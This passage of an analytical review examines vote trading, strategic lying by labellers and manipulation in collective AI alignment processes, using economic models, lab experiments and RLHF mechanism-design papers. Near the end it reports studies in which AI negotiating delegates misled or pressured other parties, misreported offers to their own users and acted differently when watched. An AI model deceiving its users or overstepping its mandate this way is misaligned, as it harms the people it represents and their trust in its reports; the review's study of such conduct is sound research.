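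Maximin rules depend on the grouping in the same way. A group that is poorly served on average counts as the worst off, but if the developer merges it with a larger, contented group, its discontent no longer shows in the average. Kim and colleagues note that maximin and many other methods for serving diverse users generally assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group, although group membership is often impossible to observe in practice. Official categories such as age or nationality are easy to record, but people in the same category may want opposite things.

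Justified representation meets this objection best because it applies to any large enough set of people who agree on something, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. Blind users would have a claim if they supported the same principle, and so would any other such group, including one that no researcher had thought of. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues doesn't need groups to be named in advance either, but it groups people only by their favourite answer.

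These rules still leave the organisers with a lot of power. They choose how many principles the constitution will contain, which determines how large a group must be to have a claim to one. People who share a problem but support differently worded solutions have no claim unless someone writes a principle they can all accept. Above all, a guarantee covers only those who take part, so even a perfectly proportional rule gives no share to a group with no members among the participants. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, but leave open how to identify these people and how much weight each should have.

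## What models and experiments show about trading and exclusion

Minorities would have less need for guaranteed shares if they could protect themselves by trading votes. That depends on how often trades do more good than harm, and on who loses when they don't. The evidence comes from economic theory, laboratory committees and legislatures. None of it concerns AI alignment, so applying it to a model's constitution requires extrapolation.

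Casella and Macé reviewed the theory and experiments and found that neither trading votes for other votes nor buying them with money is consistently beneficial. Either practice improves on honest voting only under strong assumptions.

### Where trading stops

Riker and Brams feared that one trade would lead to another without end. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) test whether this happens under a simple rule. Voters trade by handing over ballots, as in Riker and Brams's account. As long as some group of voters could exchange ballots and all be better off if the vote were held immediately, one such exchange takes place.

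If voters trade only in pairs, and exchange only the votes they need to change the results, trading always stops eventually. We can score each voter by multiplying the number of votes she holds on each issue by how much she cares about it, then adding up the results. In every trade, both partners give up votes on an issue they care about less for votes on one they care about more, so both their scores rise. The scores can't keep rising forever because the number of votes is limited.

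Larger groups complicate this because a member can gain from what the others exchange even if her own score falls. Some sequences of trades then cycle forever, but there is always one that ends. If every profitable trade has some chance of coming next, trading is certain to stop eventually.

When groups of any size may trade, the final result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other result would help someone without hurting someone else. This rules out the Riker–Brams paradox, in which trading leaves everyone worse off. Pareto optimality is a weak standard, though, because a result that gives one person everything can meet it.

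Vote trading does not reliably reach the majority-preferred result, the combination of decisions that a majority prefers to every other combination. Casella and Palfrey prove that when such a result exists, trading reaches it if there are only three voters or only two issues. With more than three voters and more than two issues, trading may lead to a different result. Park argues that honest voting already produces the majority-preferred result if there is one, so trading can at best return to it.

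Casella and Macé describe a version of the theory in which foresight makes matters worse. Voters who judge each trade by where the whole sequence of trades will end may never reach a stopping point. If they do trade and stop, they cannot end at the result the majority prefers.

### How students traded

Casella and Palfrey (2021) tested the rule in a laboratory study, also titled *Trading Votes for Votes*. According to their 2017 working paper, 85 students took part in committees of five, with two or three issues to decide. Each student started with one vote on each issue and could see how much every issue was worth to everyone.

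Students had two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, to offer to trade a vote on one issue for a vote on another. When someone accepted an offer, the student who made it saw what the trade would do and could still refuse. A computer then cast each vote as its holder would want, and the researchers paid the students according to the results.

Committees made two or three trades per round on average, and 76 per cent of two-issue rounds and 64 per cent of three-issue rounds ended with no pair able to gain from another trade. But only 17 to 26 per cent of trades immediately benefited both partners, and more than 40 per cent changed neither partner's earnings. Students often collected extra votes on issues they cared about even when those votes made no difference, perhaps as insurance against later trades.

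Later trades could also wipe out earlier gains. In the two kinds of three-issue committee, only 4 and 6 per cent of trades left both partners better off at the end of the round than before they traded. Trades that ended in losses were more than twice as common, at 12 and 14 per cent.

The majority-preferred result was the most common one in every type of committee. This is weak evidence for trading, because honest voting would have produced the same result and many trades changed nothing. The experiment also can't show whether trading raises total benefit, because honest voting already gave the highest possible total in each committee the researchers designed.

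### How a trader can end up with nothing

One of the three-issue committees shows how trading can exclude someone. The numbers are the points each student earned when an issue went her way. A plus sign means she wanted the issue to pass, and a minus sign means she wanted it to fail.

| Voter | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +23 | −10 | +18 |
| Voter 2 | −23 | −10 | −18 |
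| Voter 3 | +10 | +23 | −18 |
| Voter 4 | −10 | −23 | +18 |
| Voter 5 | +23 | +10 | −18 |

If everyone votes honestly, only A passes. The trading rule allows three sequences of trades from there, all with the same final result. For each step of the shortest sequence, the next table shows what each voter would earn if voting took place then.

| Trade | Issues that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total |
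|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 33 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 41 | 153 |
| Voter 2 gives voter 3 a vote on B for a vote on A | B | 0 | 41 | 41 | 10 | 28 | 120 |
| Voter 5 gives voter 4 a vote on B for a vote on A | A | 33 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 41 | 153 |
| Voter 3 gives voter 1 a vote on C for a vote on B | A, B and C | 41 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 33 | 125 |

Voter 2 makes the first trade and gains 13 points. Two trades later, she has lost on every issue. All her remaining votes are on the losing side, so giving one away would not change any result, and nobody has a reason to trade with her. Voters 1 and 3 took away her last wins by making a trade that suited them both, without setting out to exclude her.

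The final result is Pareto optimal, since any change that gave voter 2 something would leave another voter worse off. Three of the five voters would still prefer the original result, which had a total 28 points higher.

In the laboratory, committees with these values ended up at the original result more often than at this one. The students' untidy trading therefore protected voter 2 somewhat, but she might lose that protection among more experienced traders. In a vote on a constitution, a small group could likewise make a good early deal and then lose its bargaining power when others trade with each other.

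### When a trade helps the whole group

Jones asks how often a trade would help the whole group if the partners knew nothing about each other's preferences. In his main example, 11 people vote on two issues. Each person assigns each issue a value between −1 and 1, and the size of that value, her stake, is how much she cares about it. Everyone knows how values are spread across the population, but nobody knows another person's values.

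Jones judges the effect on the group by taking his formula for a trader's expected gain and replacing the trader's value for each issue with everyone's.

A trade can reverse a result only if the vote is close. Suppose a trade passes issue 1, which would otherwise have failed by six votes to five. Apart from the two trading partners, five people opposed the issue and four supported it. These nine people's gains and losses mostly cancel out, but on average they lose one person's stake as a group. The same happens if the trade reverses issue 2.

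When each voter is equally likely to be for or against each issue, Jones's equations reduce to a simple comparison. Let m be the average stake, and let w₁ and w₂ be the partner's stakes in the two issues. If u₁ and u₂ are the trader's stakes, the trade helps the group on average when

(u₁ − u₂) + (w₂ − w₁) > 2m

The partners' combined gain must therefore exceed two average stakes, one for each result that might change. The same comparison applies in the three-bloc example, where A and B together gain 6 and C loses 2x.

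The trader doesn't know her partner's stakes, so she can only expect the gap between them to be the average, d. Her own gap must then be larger than 2m − d. If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1/2 and d is 1/3, so her stakes in the two issues must differ by more than 2/3. Everyone with unequal stakes wants to trade, but only one trade in nine meets this condition.

The table compares this case with two other populations that Jones considers. The final column shows the average change in the group's total when a trade reverses one of the results. The total adds the stakes of voters who win and subtracts the stakes of voters who lose.

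| How much people care | Average stake, m | Average gap, d | Gap needed to help the group | Trades that help | Average change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 11% | −0.33 |
| Mostly a little | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 24.5% | −0.13 |
| Mostly a lot | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.07 | None | −0.80 |

Trades do least harm when most people are fairly indifferent, because the bystanders have less to lose. When most people care a lot, even the largest possible gap between two stakes, which is 1, isn't large enough. The number of voters doesn't affect these percentages, although a trade in a larger group is less likely to change anything.

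Trades can be more likely to help the group when opinion is lopsided. In one of Jones's examples, 10 per cent of people support both issues, 30 per cent oppose both, 20 per cent support only the first and 40 per cent support only the second. About 18.5 per cent of trades then help the group.

In a much more skewed example, about 95 per cent do. Half the voters oppose each issue and half support it, but the opponents have an average stake of 0.83 and the supporters 0.17. Trading lets people who care a lot defeat measures that others barely want, as Buchanan and Tullock hoped.

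Jones built this last example to favour trading, and trading's advantage shrinks when everyone may trade. Many voters then move votes in the same direction, so each trade is less likely to matter and some become harmful. The results for the other examples change little.

Jones also used real preferences from a large 2020 survey of American voters. Respondents rated government action on economic inequality and the level of government regulation from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). If people with these views formed a committee, about 38.5 per cent of trades would help the group, so a trade would be more likely to do harm than good. The figure counts trades without measuring the size of their effects, so a few very helpful trades could still outweigh many slightly harmful ones. It also relies on the ratings being accurate, although respondents gave up nothing by choosing 7.

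The model leaves out much of real bargaining. Voters exchange one vote for one vote, with a single partner they know nothing about. They can't offer votes on several minor issues for one vote on a vital issue, or form larger groups. Real participants would usually know something about each other and could look for partners with the opposite priorities. This would raise the partners' combined gain, including w₂ − w₁, making more trades worthwhile for the group. It would also help people find the votes that change results, but they would still have no reason to consider the bystanders' losses.

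However, Jones finds that the trades that help the group are also those from which the traders gain the most. If people traded only when they cared far more about one issue than the other, trading would have better results. Organisers could encourage this by limiting each participant to one or two trades, although participants might still choose bad ones.

### Buying votes with money

Money would let people trade votes without finding a partner who has the opposite priorities. But an ordinary market in votes has no price that balances supply and demand, as the example of Ann, Alex and Bob showed. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) avoids this problem by letting people choose at random between buying and selling, so that supply and demand need to match only on average.

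In this model, each voter is equally likely to be on either side. At the resulting price, everyone offers to sell except the two voters who care most. The one who cares most tries to buy enough votes to control the decision, while the other sometimes does the same and sometimes sells. If anyone trades, one person gets a majority of the votes and decides alone.

A simple calculation shows why this does badly in a large group. Suppose each voter's stake is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and voters gain their stake if they win and lose it if they don't. Suppose also that the person with the largest stake always decides, which is the best the market could do here. With five voters, the total averages 0.83 when she decides and 0.94 under majority rule. With 101 voters, the averages are about 1.0 and 4.0. The average total can't exceed 1 when she decides, because her own stake can't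 exceed 1 and everyone else is as likely to lose as to win.

Casella and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, the market produces a lower average total than majority rule once the group is large enough, whatever the spread of stakes. People who sell their votes get paid but have no say in the decision.

In these calculations nobody belongs to a permanent minority. Casella and Macé describe a later model, by Casella and Sébastien Turban, in which everyone knows which side is larger. The person who cares most on each side may try to buy control, and the size of her side matters little. In a very large electorate, the minority wins about half the time whether it makes up 10 or 40 per cent of the voters. Trading therefore keeps the minority from being shut out, but the minority wins more often than the strength of its members' feelings justifies.

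Bargaining through representatives can work better than an open market for votes. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) compares such a market with a deal between the leaders of the two sides. In an experiment that Casella and Macé describe, with three people on one side and two on the other, the leaders made too few deals but still achieved a higher total payoff than majority rule would have. The open market let the minority win too often and lowered the total payoff.

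Another way to protect people is to allow trades only when every member of the majority offers to sell. In a model by Tomas Philipson and James Snyder, a manager arranges trades under this rule and divides the payment equally among the sellers. No trade can then leave anyone worse off, but some good trades become impossible. Suppose a proposal would bring three supporters gains of 1, 1 and 5 and two opponents losses of 4 each. Defeating it would be better overall, since the losses add up to 8 and the gains to 7. But the supporter who gains 5 won't sell for less than that, so equal payments would cost the opponents at least 15, and stopping the proposal is worth only 8 to them.

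### Why trading does better when power is shared

Many of these problems arise because a majority vote gives one side everything. A power-sharing system instead gives each side influence according to its share of the votes. For example, if 60 per cent of participants want blunt answers and 40 per cent want gentle ones, a model might be blunt 60 per cent of the time.

Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros studied a market for votes under such a system. In the version that Casella and Macé consider most favourable, voters don't know each other's preferences, and each is equally likely to favour either side. Every voter in that version can expect to do at least as well as if trading were forbidden.

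This is because a traded vote affects bystanders differently under the two systems. Under majority rule, it matters only when it overturns a narrow majority, so slightly more bystanders lose than gain. In a power-sharing system with 100 voters, every vote moves the result by one percentage point, however close the contest is, so bystanders' expected gains and losses cancel out if they are equally likely to be on either side.

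In laboratory tests by Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros, vote trading raised total benefit under power-sharing and lowered it under majority rule, which is consistent with the theory. However, the gains were less widespread than the theory predicted, and some participants lost in the long run.

The favourable result also depends heavily on balanced opinion. Suppose 70 of 100 voters oppose a clause and one of the opponents trades her vote to a supporter. Of the 98 bystanders, 69 oppose the clause and 29 support it. If the trade shifts the result by one percentage point, the bystanders lose a net 0.4 of an average person's stake, while the buyer gains only a hundredth of her own. The same trade would not change the outcome under majority rule.

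The effects of vote trading also depend on what people know about each other's preferences. Xefteris and Ziros find that when everyone knows everyone's preferences, only the person on each side who cares most buys votes. The result then depends on how strongly those two people feel, and total benefit can be lower than without trading.

These studies are directly relevant to proportional chances voting and to models that give proportional answers. Both would reduce the harm from a single trade. In the three-bloc example, the lottery cut C's extra loss to a third. But neither would make trading safe for a bloc like C, because the other participants' preferences would predictably lean against that bloc.

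### Evidence from legislatures

In a plain-language summary of their review, Casella and Macé (2020) say that vote trading is well documented in the US Congress and among the member states of international organisations. It is much less clear how common vote trading is or whether it does any good.

One method of detecting vote trading is to look for votes that seem to go against a legislator's interests. In the 1990s, Thomas Stratmann identified votes that members of Congress had cast against their constituents' interests. According to Casella and Palfrey, he attributed a substantial share of these votes, including some on agricultural bills, to vote trading. Party pressure or a legislator's own convictions could produce some of the same votes, so the method depends on how well the researcher can rule these out.

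Earlier work on vote trading had covered only a few votes or members, so *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* looks for networks of legislators who support each other's bills. This method assumes that trades take place between pairs and that both partners gain. Casella and Palfrey made the same assumptions in their laboratory experiment, but most of the trades there didn't immediately benefit both partners. If legislators trade as the students in that experiment did, the method will miss many of their deals. It also can't test whether trading benefits the traders, because it assumes that it does.

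Some deals don't appear in the voting record. Much of the bargaining in Congress takes place in committees, whose members combine provisions for several interests in one bill before the full chamber votes. Researchers who study only the final votes will count the supporters of such a bill as agreeing with each other.

Field evidence supports the claim that legislators trade votes, which hardly anyone disputes. Showing who loses from these trades also requires knowing how legislators would have voted without them and how much each result mattered to the people affected. In a laboratory, experimenters know both because they set them, but this also makes the committees artificial.

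### How far a committee resembles an alignment process

The case for trading is strongest when one side cares a lot about a clause, the other side barely cares, and those who care have votes that others want. A clause that helps blind users and has little effect on anyone else might meet these conditions. Trading is likely to do harm on political or religious clauses where both sides feel strongly, because a deal that overturns a narrow majority then does serious harm to people outside the deal.

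A researcher could estimate which kind of disagreement is more common by using the intensity ratings in OpenAI's follow-up data to calculate average stakes and gaps, much as Jones used the voter survey. The ratings would need care, because participants gave up nothing by giving high scores and did not all judge the same prompts. An estimate for AI behaviour would still be more useful than one for economic regulation.

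The committees in these studies are also much smaller than most public consultations, and their votes are binding. An elected or randomly chosen assembly with authority over a constitution would resemble them most, especially if a few organised groups held most of the seats.

Finally, the models and experiments count gains and losses only for people who have a vote, and many people affected by an AI system won't have one. If the voters are a fair sample of everyone affected, their gains and losses give some idea of what happens to the rest. Otherwise, a trade could look beneficial among the voters and still do more harm than good to everyone else.

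## Whether stakeholders could organise trades, and whether limits would hold

No published study appears to have looked for vote trading in a collective alignment process, and there has been little to study. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the major AI companies have explored democratic ways of aligning their models but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. For now, the best way to predict whether people would trade votes in a process is to check whether it meets the conditions for a trade.

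### Polls, labellers and councils

The table compares an anonymous online poll like the 2023 constitution exercise, a pool of paid labellers who compare a model's answers, and a small council that meets over a long period.

| Condition for a trade | Online poll of 1,000 | Paid labellers | Council of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on several issues | Yes, though each person sees only some statements | No, each person judges whole answers | Yes |
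| Votes that can change a result | Rarely, unless many people act together | Rarely, unless they exaggerate | Often |
| Ways to find a partner | None on the platform | Few | Regular contact |
| Ways to check a promise | None | None | Good, if members vote openly |

Vote trading between individuals is nearly impossible in the poll. Even when opinion is evenly divided and both partners switch a vote as agreed, the trade has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of changing the result on each issue. Neither partner can check that the other kept the bargain. Labellers have even less to trade because they don't vote on issues.

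Trading looks much more likely in the council Frazier proposes. Its 100 randomly chosen citizens would serve for two years and select three constitutions. To qualify for federal contracts, an AI company would have to train its model on one of them. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would analyse the candidates and their risks but not choose among them.

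The members would get to know one another during three months of training. They could not trade votes on single clauses at first, because the constitutions would arrive finished, but they could trade support for the three places. Frazier calls his account a brief sketch, and much would depend on the voting rule. For example, 49 members might want constitution D, while three groups of 17 want A, B and C respectively, and each member may vote for up to three constitutions. If all members vote only for their favourite, D comes first. If the three smaller groups agree to support one another's favourites, A, B and C get 51 votes each and D loses.

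The deal would fail if each member had only one vote. Any 26 members who agreed on a constitution could then guarantee it a place, because the other 74 could not give three rivals 26 votes each.

Some features of the proposal make a deal less valuable. Companies could choose any of the three constitutions, or give up the contracts and use their own, so a group might trade for a place among the three and then find that no company adopted its constitution. The next council could also replace it. But CAISI could reconvene the council during its term and suggest amendments if AI capabilities had outgrown a constitution. Members voting on particular changes could then return a favour on one amendment with a vote on the next.

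### How one labeller can steer a model

A labeller who has nobody to trade with can still gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two possible answers. The method being manipulated estimates what each labeller values and trains the model to give the answer with the highest total value. Suppose the first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about sources.

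| Answer | Value to the first labeller (brevity) | Value to the second labeller (sources) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the model gives answer a. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity. Answer a then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its reported total falls to 0.5, while b's stays at 0.75. The model switches to b, so she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the second labeller gets nothing.

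Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the maximin method, which tries to protect the worst-off group, has the same weakness. In their worst case, one lying labeller eliminates almost all the benefit, however many other labellers there are. She claims to care enormously about a feature that neither she nor anyone else values, because the answer she slightly prefers has that feature.

These proofs show what could happen, but they don't measure how often real labellers lie. Many labellers probably have little reason to, since they are paid for the work and may never use the model. Someone with a political cause, or a company that wanted the model to favour its products, would have more reason.

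### What it costs to make honesty safe

A developer could look for a training method that gives no labeller a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the total benefit from any such method is, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of labellers.

Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting rules. A strategyproof rule either always follows the same voter or can choose only between two options fixed in advance. A later extension also allows lotteries over such rules, including random dictatorship.

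Suppose 100 labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and they see almost no value in anything else. The shared second choice has a total value of 99, but a rule that follows one person picks that person's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. A rule that fixes two answers in advance will probably leave out the compromise if there are many possible compromises. So a method that nobody can manipulate may fail to choose an answer that the labellers would agree on within a few minutes of talking.

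Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. Their method, the pessimistic median, then works as follows:

1. For each labeller, estimate the weights on the features that best explain her comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that her comparisons do not rule out. The range narrows as she makes more comparisons.
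3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's range and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible model by the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five labellers give a feature weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the last labeller reports 400 instead. The average would rise from 0.6 to about 80.

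With limited data, a labeller can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates may change the sign of a median weight. The limit on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. As the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, the model approaches the one with the highest total benefit, if the median weight stays close to the average. That condition fails when a minority feels strongly. If 60 labellers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 give it −1, the average is −0.34 but the median is 0.1, so the model will have the feature even though it does more harm than good.

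### Why the median fails against partners

This protection covers a single labeller when everyone else's answers are fixed, so it doesn't cover labellers who coordinate. With perfect data, the model has a feature whenever its median weight is positive, meaning most labellers want it, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF approaches a similar rule if labellers' choices are so consistent that they can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it.

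A and B can therefore get around the median just as they can get around clause-by-clause voting. If each reports a positive weight for the feature the other wants, both medians become positive.

Strangers on a crowdwork platform would struggle to arrange vote trades. It would be easier for people who work in the same office, or for an employer that supplied many of a developer's labellers and told them how to answer.

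### Charging people for their influence

Payments can also discourage lying. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that share the cost of one model, such as hospitals in the same city or departments of a company. They prove that, without payments, a group that sees at least a little value in every answer but prefers some to others can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. In their experiments with real language models, groups could also gain by lying.

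Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each participant for the loss her participation causes the others. In the example of the two labellers, if the first is honest, the model gives answer a, which the second would have chosen anyway, so the first pays nothing and keeps her 0.5. If the first lies to get answer b, the second loses 0.5 and the first must pay that amount. This leaves her with 0.25, so she does better by being honest.

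However, payments do not stop two groups from lying together. If x is 4 in the three-bloc example, each clause does more harm than good. A and B can each claim that clause 1 is worth 10 to them. With C's loss of 4, the reported total is 16 and the clause passes. Neither pays, because the clause would have passed on the other's claim alone. They then do the same with clause 2. Over the two clauses, A and B each gain 3 and C loses 8, exactly as if A and B had traded votes.

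Payments may still suit hospitals that already split a bill. They seem a poor fit for a public consultation, where people whose needs differ most from everyone else's would tend to pay the most. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical, and they designed their method to work without them.

### Manipulation before anyone votes

So far, everyone has accepted the process as it stands and tried to do well within it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, also considers people who change the process. He counts any action that shifts society's combined values in the actor's favour as manipulation, and sorts such actions by which of three decisions they affect:

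- Standing, or who counts. A designer could include only people likely to agree with her. After the design is settled, an opponent could keep people away with threats or tell them the wrong voting day. Baum's most extreme example is killing everyone who holds rival views.
- Measurement, or how the process finds out what people value. A designer could ask loaded questions or leave options off a survey. Others could spread disinformation.
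- Aggregation, or how the process combines people's values. A designer could choose groups or weights that favour one side, much as politicians gerrymander electoral districts.

Hackers could interfere with all three. Baum also discusses tactical voting, but his table of manipulations has no entry for vote trading.

A developer that chooses the participants, the questions and the voting rule has much more power than two participants who swap votes. Baum points out that a designer could survey the ethically defensible options and pick whichever best serves her own interests, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

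Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which changes what people value, so some manipulation is good. He argues that the standard for telling good manipulation from bad cannot come from society's combined values, because that standard helps determine those values. Vote trading raises the same problem, because participants can't settle by voting whether to allow it until someone has decided whether they may trade votes in that vote.

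### Finding partners by software

Difficulty finding a partner has probably prevented more trades in large polls than any rule has. AI tools could remove that difficulty by asking each participant what she cares about and proposing trades.

Matching many people at once also makes each swap more worthwhile. Suppose 1,001 people vote on two clauses. Fifty strongly support clause 1 and mildly oppose clause 2, another fifty strongly support clause 2 and mildly oppose clause 1, and the other 901 are equally likely to vote either way on each. If everyone votes honestly, each clause has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If a matching service pairs up the two groups of fifty, all 100 people vote for both clauses, and each clause passes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the other 901 opposed a clause, those 100 votes would almost never save it, but many of the decisions in a consultation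 could be close enough for matching to change the result.

Huang and colleagues defend the 2023 exercise as fair partly because every participant was equally able to express views and vote. A matching service that only some participants used would undermine that equality without breaking any of the platform's rules.

### Software that drafts compromises

AI can also look for a text that people will accept without trading votes. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind developed and Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. Frazier says it helps large groups find consensus statements on complex topics. It looks for common ground on a question, whereas a vote trade lets each side win a different question. If it found milder versions of clauses 1 and 2 that C would accept, A and B might have less reason to trade at C's expense.

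A majority is enough in Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, which describes a way for a community to write a document such as a constitution. A language model acts as mediator, and the basic process has four steps:

1. Each person starts alone, with her own ideal text.
2. The mediator picks two coalitions and drafts a text between theirs, giving the larger one more weight.
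3. The members of both coalitions vote on the draft. In the simplest version, a person accepts it if it is closer to her ideal than the rule now in force.
4. The mediator repeats this until one coalition contains a majority.

Suppose a rule sets how freely a model gives medical advice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three equal groups want 0, 2 and 9, and the current rule is 6. The mediator suggests 1 to the first two groups. Both accept, and the process stops because they are a majority. This compromise brings the rule within 1 point of what each of them wants, but moves it from 3 points to 8 points away from what the third group wants.

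Organisers can raise the threshold to a supermajority or to unanimity. In this example, requiring unanimity would leave the rule at 6, because the first group accepts only a lower number and the third only a higher one.

Briman and colleagues tested their system on simulated participants, who reached texts that a majority supported. The researchers assume that the mediator knows everyone's ideal text, which is much of the information a manipulative drafter would need to build packages. They also suggest that each coalition could run its own copy of the mediator. That would help small groups look for allies, but a group trying to assemble a bare majority could use it too.

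### When AI systems negotiate for people

People could go further and have AI delegates bargain for them. Experiments in 2026 give some idea of what might happen, although none involved trading votes on a constitution.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one language model play the representatives of three groups. One representative chose a plan to put to the vote, and each group got a fallback payoff if the plan failed. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 of the games, each of which was played under two conditions. In these games, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Only two plans passed under unanimity, and both helped all three groups.

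A later experiment with another model looked at which compromises reached the vote under unanimity. In one game the choices were these:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another plan | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

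The second group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The other two voted yes, so the offer would have passed under majority rule. A rule based only on total benefit would also have chosen it, because it had the highest total.

In 60 such games, the groups agreed on a plan that helped all of them only six times. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, this rose to 31, but a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan about half the time. Delegates told to do the best for their own group may therefore need a lot of help to find compromises, even when a veto makes compromise necessary.

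*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Participants could use an AI advisor, a coach that commented on their proposals, or a delegate that acted for them. Total gains rose significantly only when groups had access to delegates. In those groups, even people bargaining without help gained 21.6 per cent more, because the delegates proposed better exchanges. Participants nevertheless preferred the advisor to the delegate, by 44 per cent to 19 per cent, and often changed or ignored good advice.

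The spillover to other people might not carry over to votes. When two players exchange chips, the third keeps all of hers, although the exchange may affect what she can get later. But the results of both votes apply to the third stakeholder even if only the other two traded. Delegates that are better at finding exchanges could therefore make everyone better off in a chip market but leave the third stakeholder worse off in a vote.

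Delegates also can't always be trusted. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, some with a simulated user who gave her agent information and approved the final deal. Agents with a user won 13.7 per cent more on average. But they were about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, and in 14.3 per cent of games they treated their own user similarly. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Others promised things outside the scope of the negotiation.

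A delegate that behaved like this in a vote trade might promise a vote its user hadn't agreed to give, or exaggerate what it had won in return. The user could detect the exaggeration from the result, but only if she knew how everyone would have voted without the deal.

On this evidence, AI tools seem likely to make it easier to reach whatever kind of agreement the voting rule requires. If everyone must consent, they may find compromises that people would have missed. They will also help majorities form where a majority is enough, and nothing in these experiments suggests that delegates would make an effort to include a group whose votes they did not need.

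### Which limits would survive

A secret ballot stops trading partners from checking each other's votes. But if people vote online, a participant could give her login to her partner or to a delegate they both trust. That comes close to the exchange of ballots that Riker and Brams assumed, in which neither side can take back a vote. Organisers could let people privately change their votes until the deadline, so that having someone's login would not guarantee how that person's vote is finally cast. They could also have people vote in person, which is easy for a council of 100 but impractical for a large poll.

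Bans on trading look weaker. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* attributes the practice to simple majority voting, which gives legislators one vote per issue however much they care, and a ban leaves that incentive in place. AI delegates may also exchange votes without making an agreement that a ban could prohibit. *NomicLaw* (2025) had language-model agents propose rules and vote on them, and measured how often an agent voted for another that had supported it in the previous round. This was more common when all the agents ran on the same model. Many stakeholders would probably choose the same few popular models as delegates, so their delegates might start returning favours without being asked.

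Software could help enforce a rule that partners must disclose their deals. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulated the talks that produced the Flemish government in 2019 and traced each clause of the resulting agreement to a party and its manifesto. A similar tool could show which groups got what they wanted from a constitution, though not whether they had made a deal. If organisers supplied the delegates, they could record every offer the delegates made, but participants could still bargain with their own tools.

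Some anti-collusion technology looks for coordinated reports and penalises them. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) applies this to sensors whose readings determine a payment. Each sensor loses points if its reading differs from its peers'. In a test with eight sensors, any group that inflated its readings together was penalised unless it included all eight. The penalty shrank as the group grew, so the system depends on identity checks that prevent one person from controlling all the sensors.

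This works for sensors because they measure the same thing. Stakeholders want different things, so a system that penalised people for differing from their peers would punish minorities for their honest preferences. Identity checks are more useful. Without them, one person could use AI to answer a poll as hundreds of invented participants, and would not need to trade with anyone. But checks also make a poll less anonymous, and may deter some people from taking part.

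The 2023 exercise showed each participant only some of the statements, which made votes harder to trade, but matching software would soon overcome that protection. If each of 1,000 people saw a random one in eight of the statements, two people who wanted to trade would have only a 1 in 64 chance of each holding the vote the other wanted. But about 125 people would see any given statement, and software could search all of them for a match. Separate panels would protect better against trading, however good the software was.

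A council choosing whole constitutions can't divide its work in this way. Giving each member a single vote would probably protect those outside a deal better than a ban would. The three groups of 17 could still bargain in private, with whatever tools they liked, but they could not exclude the other 49.
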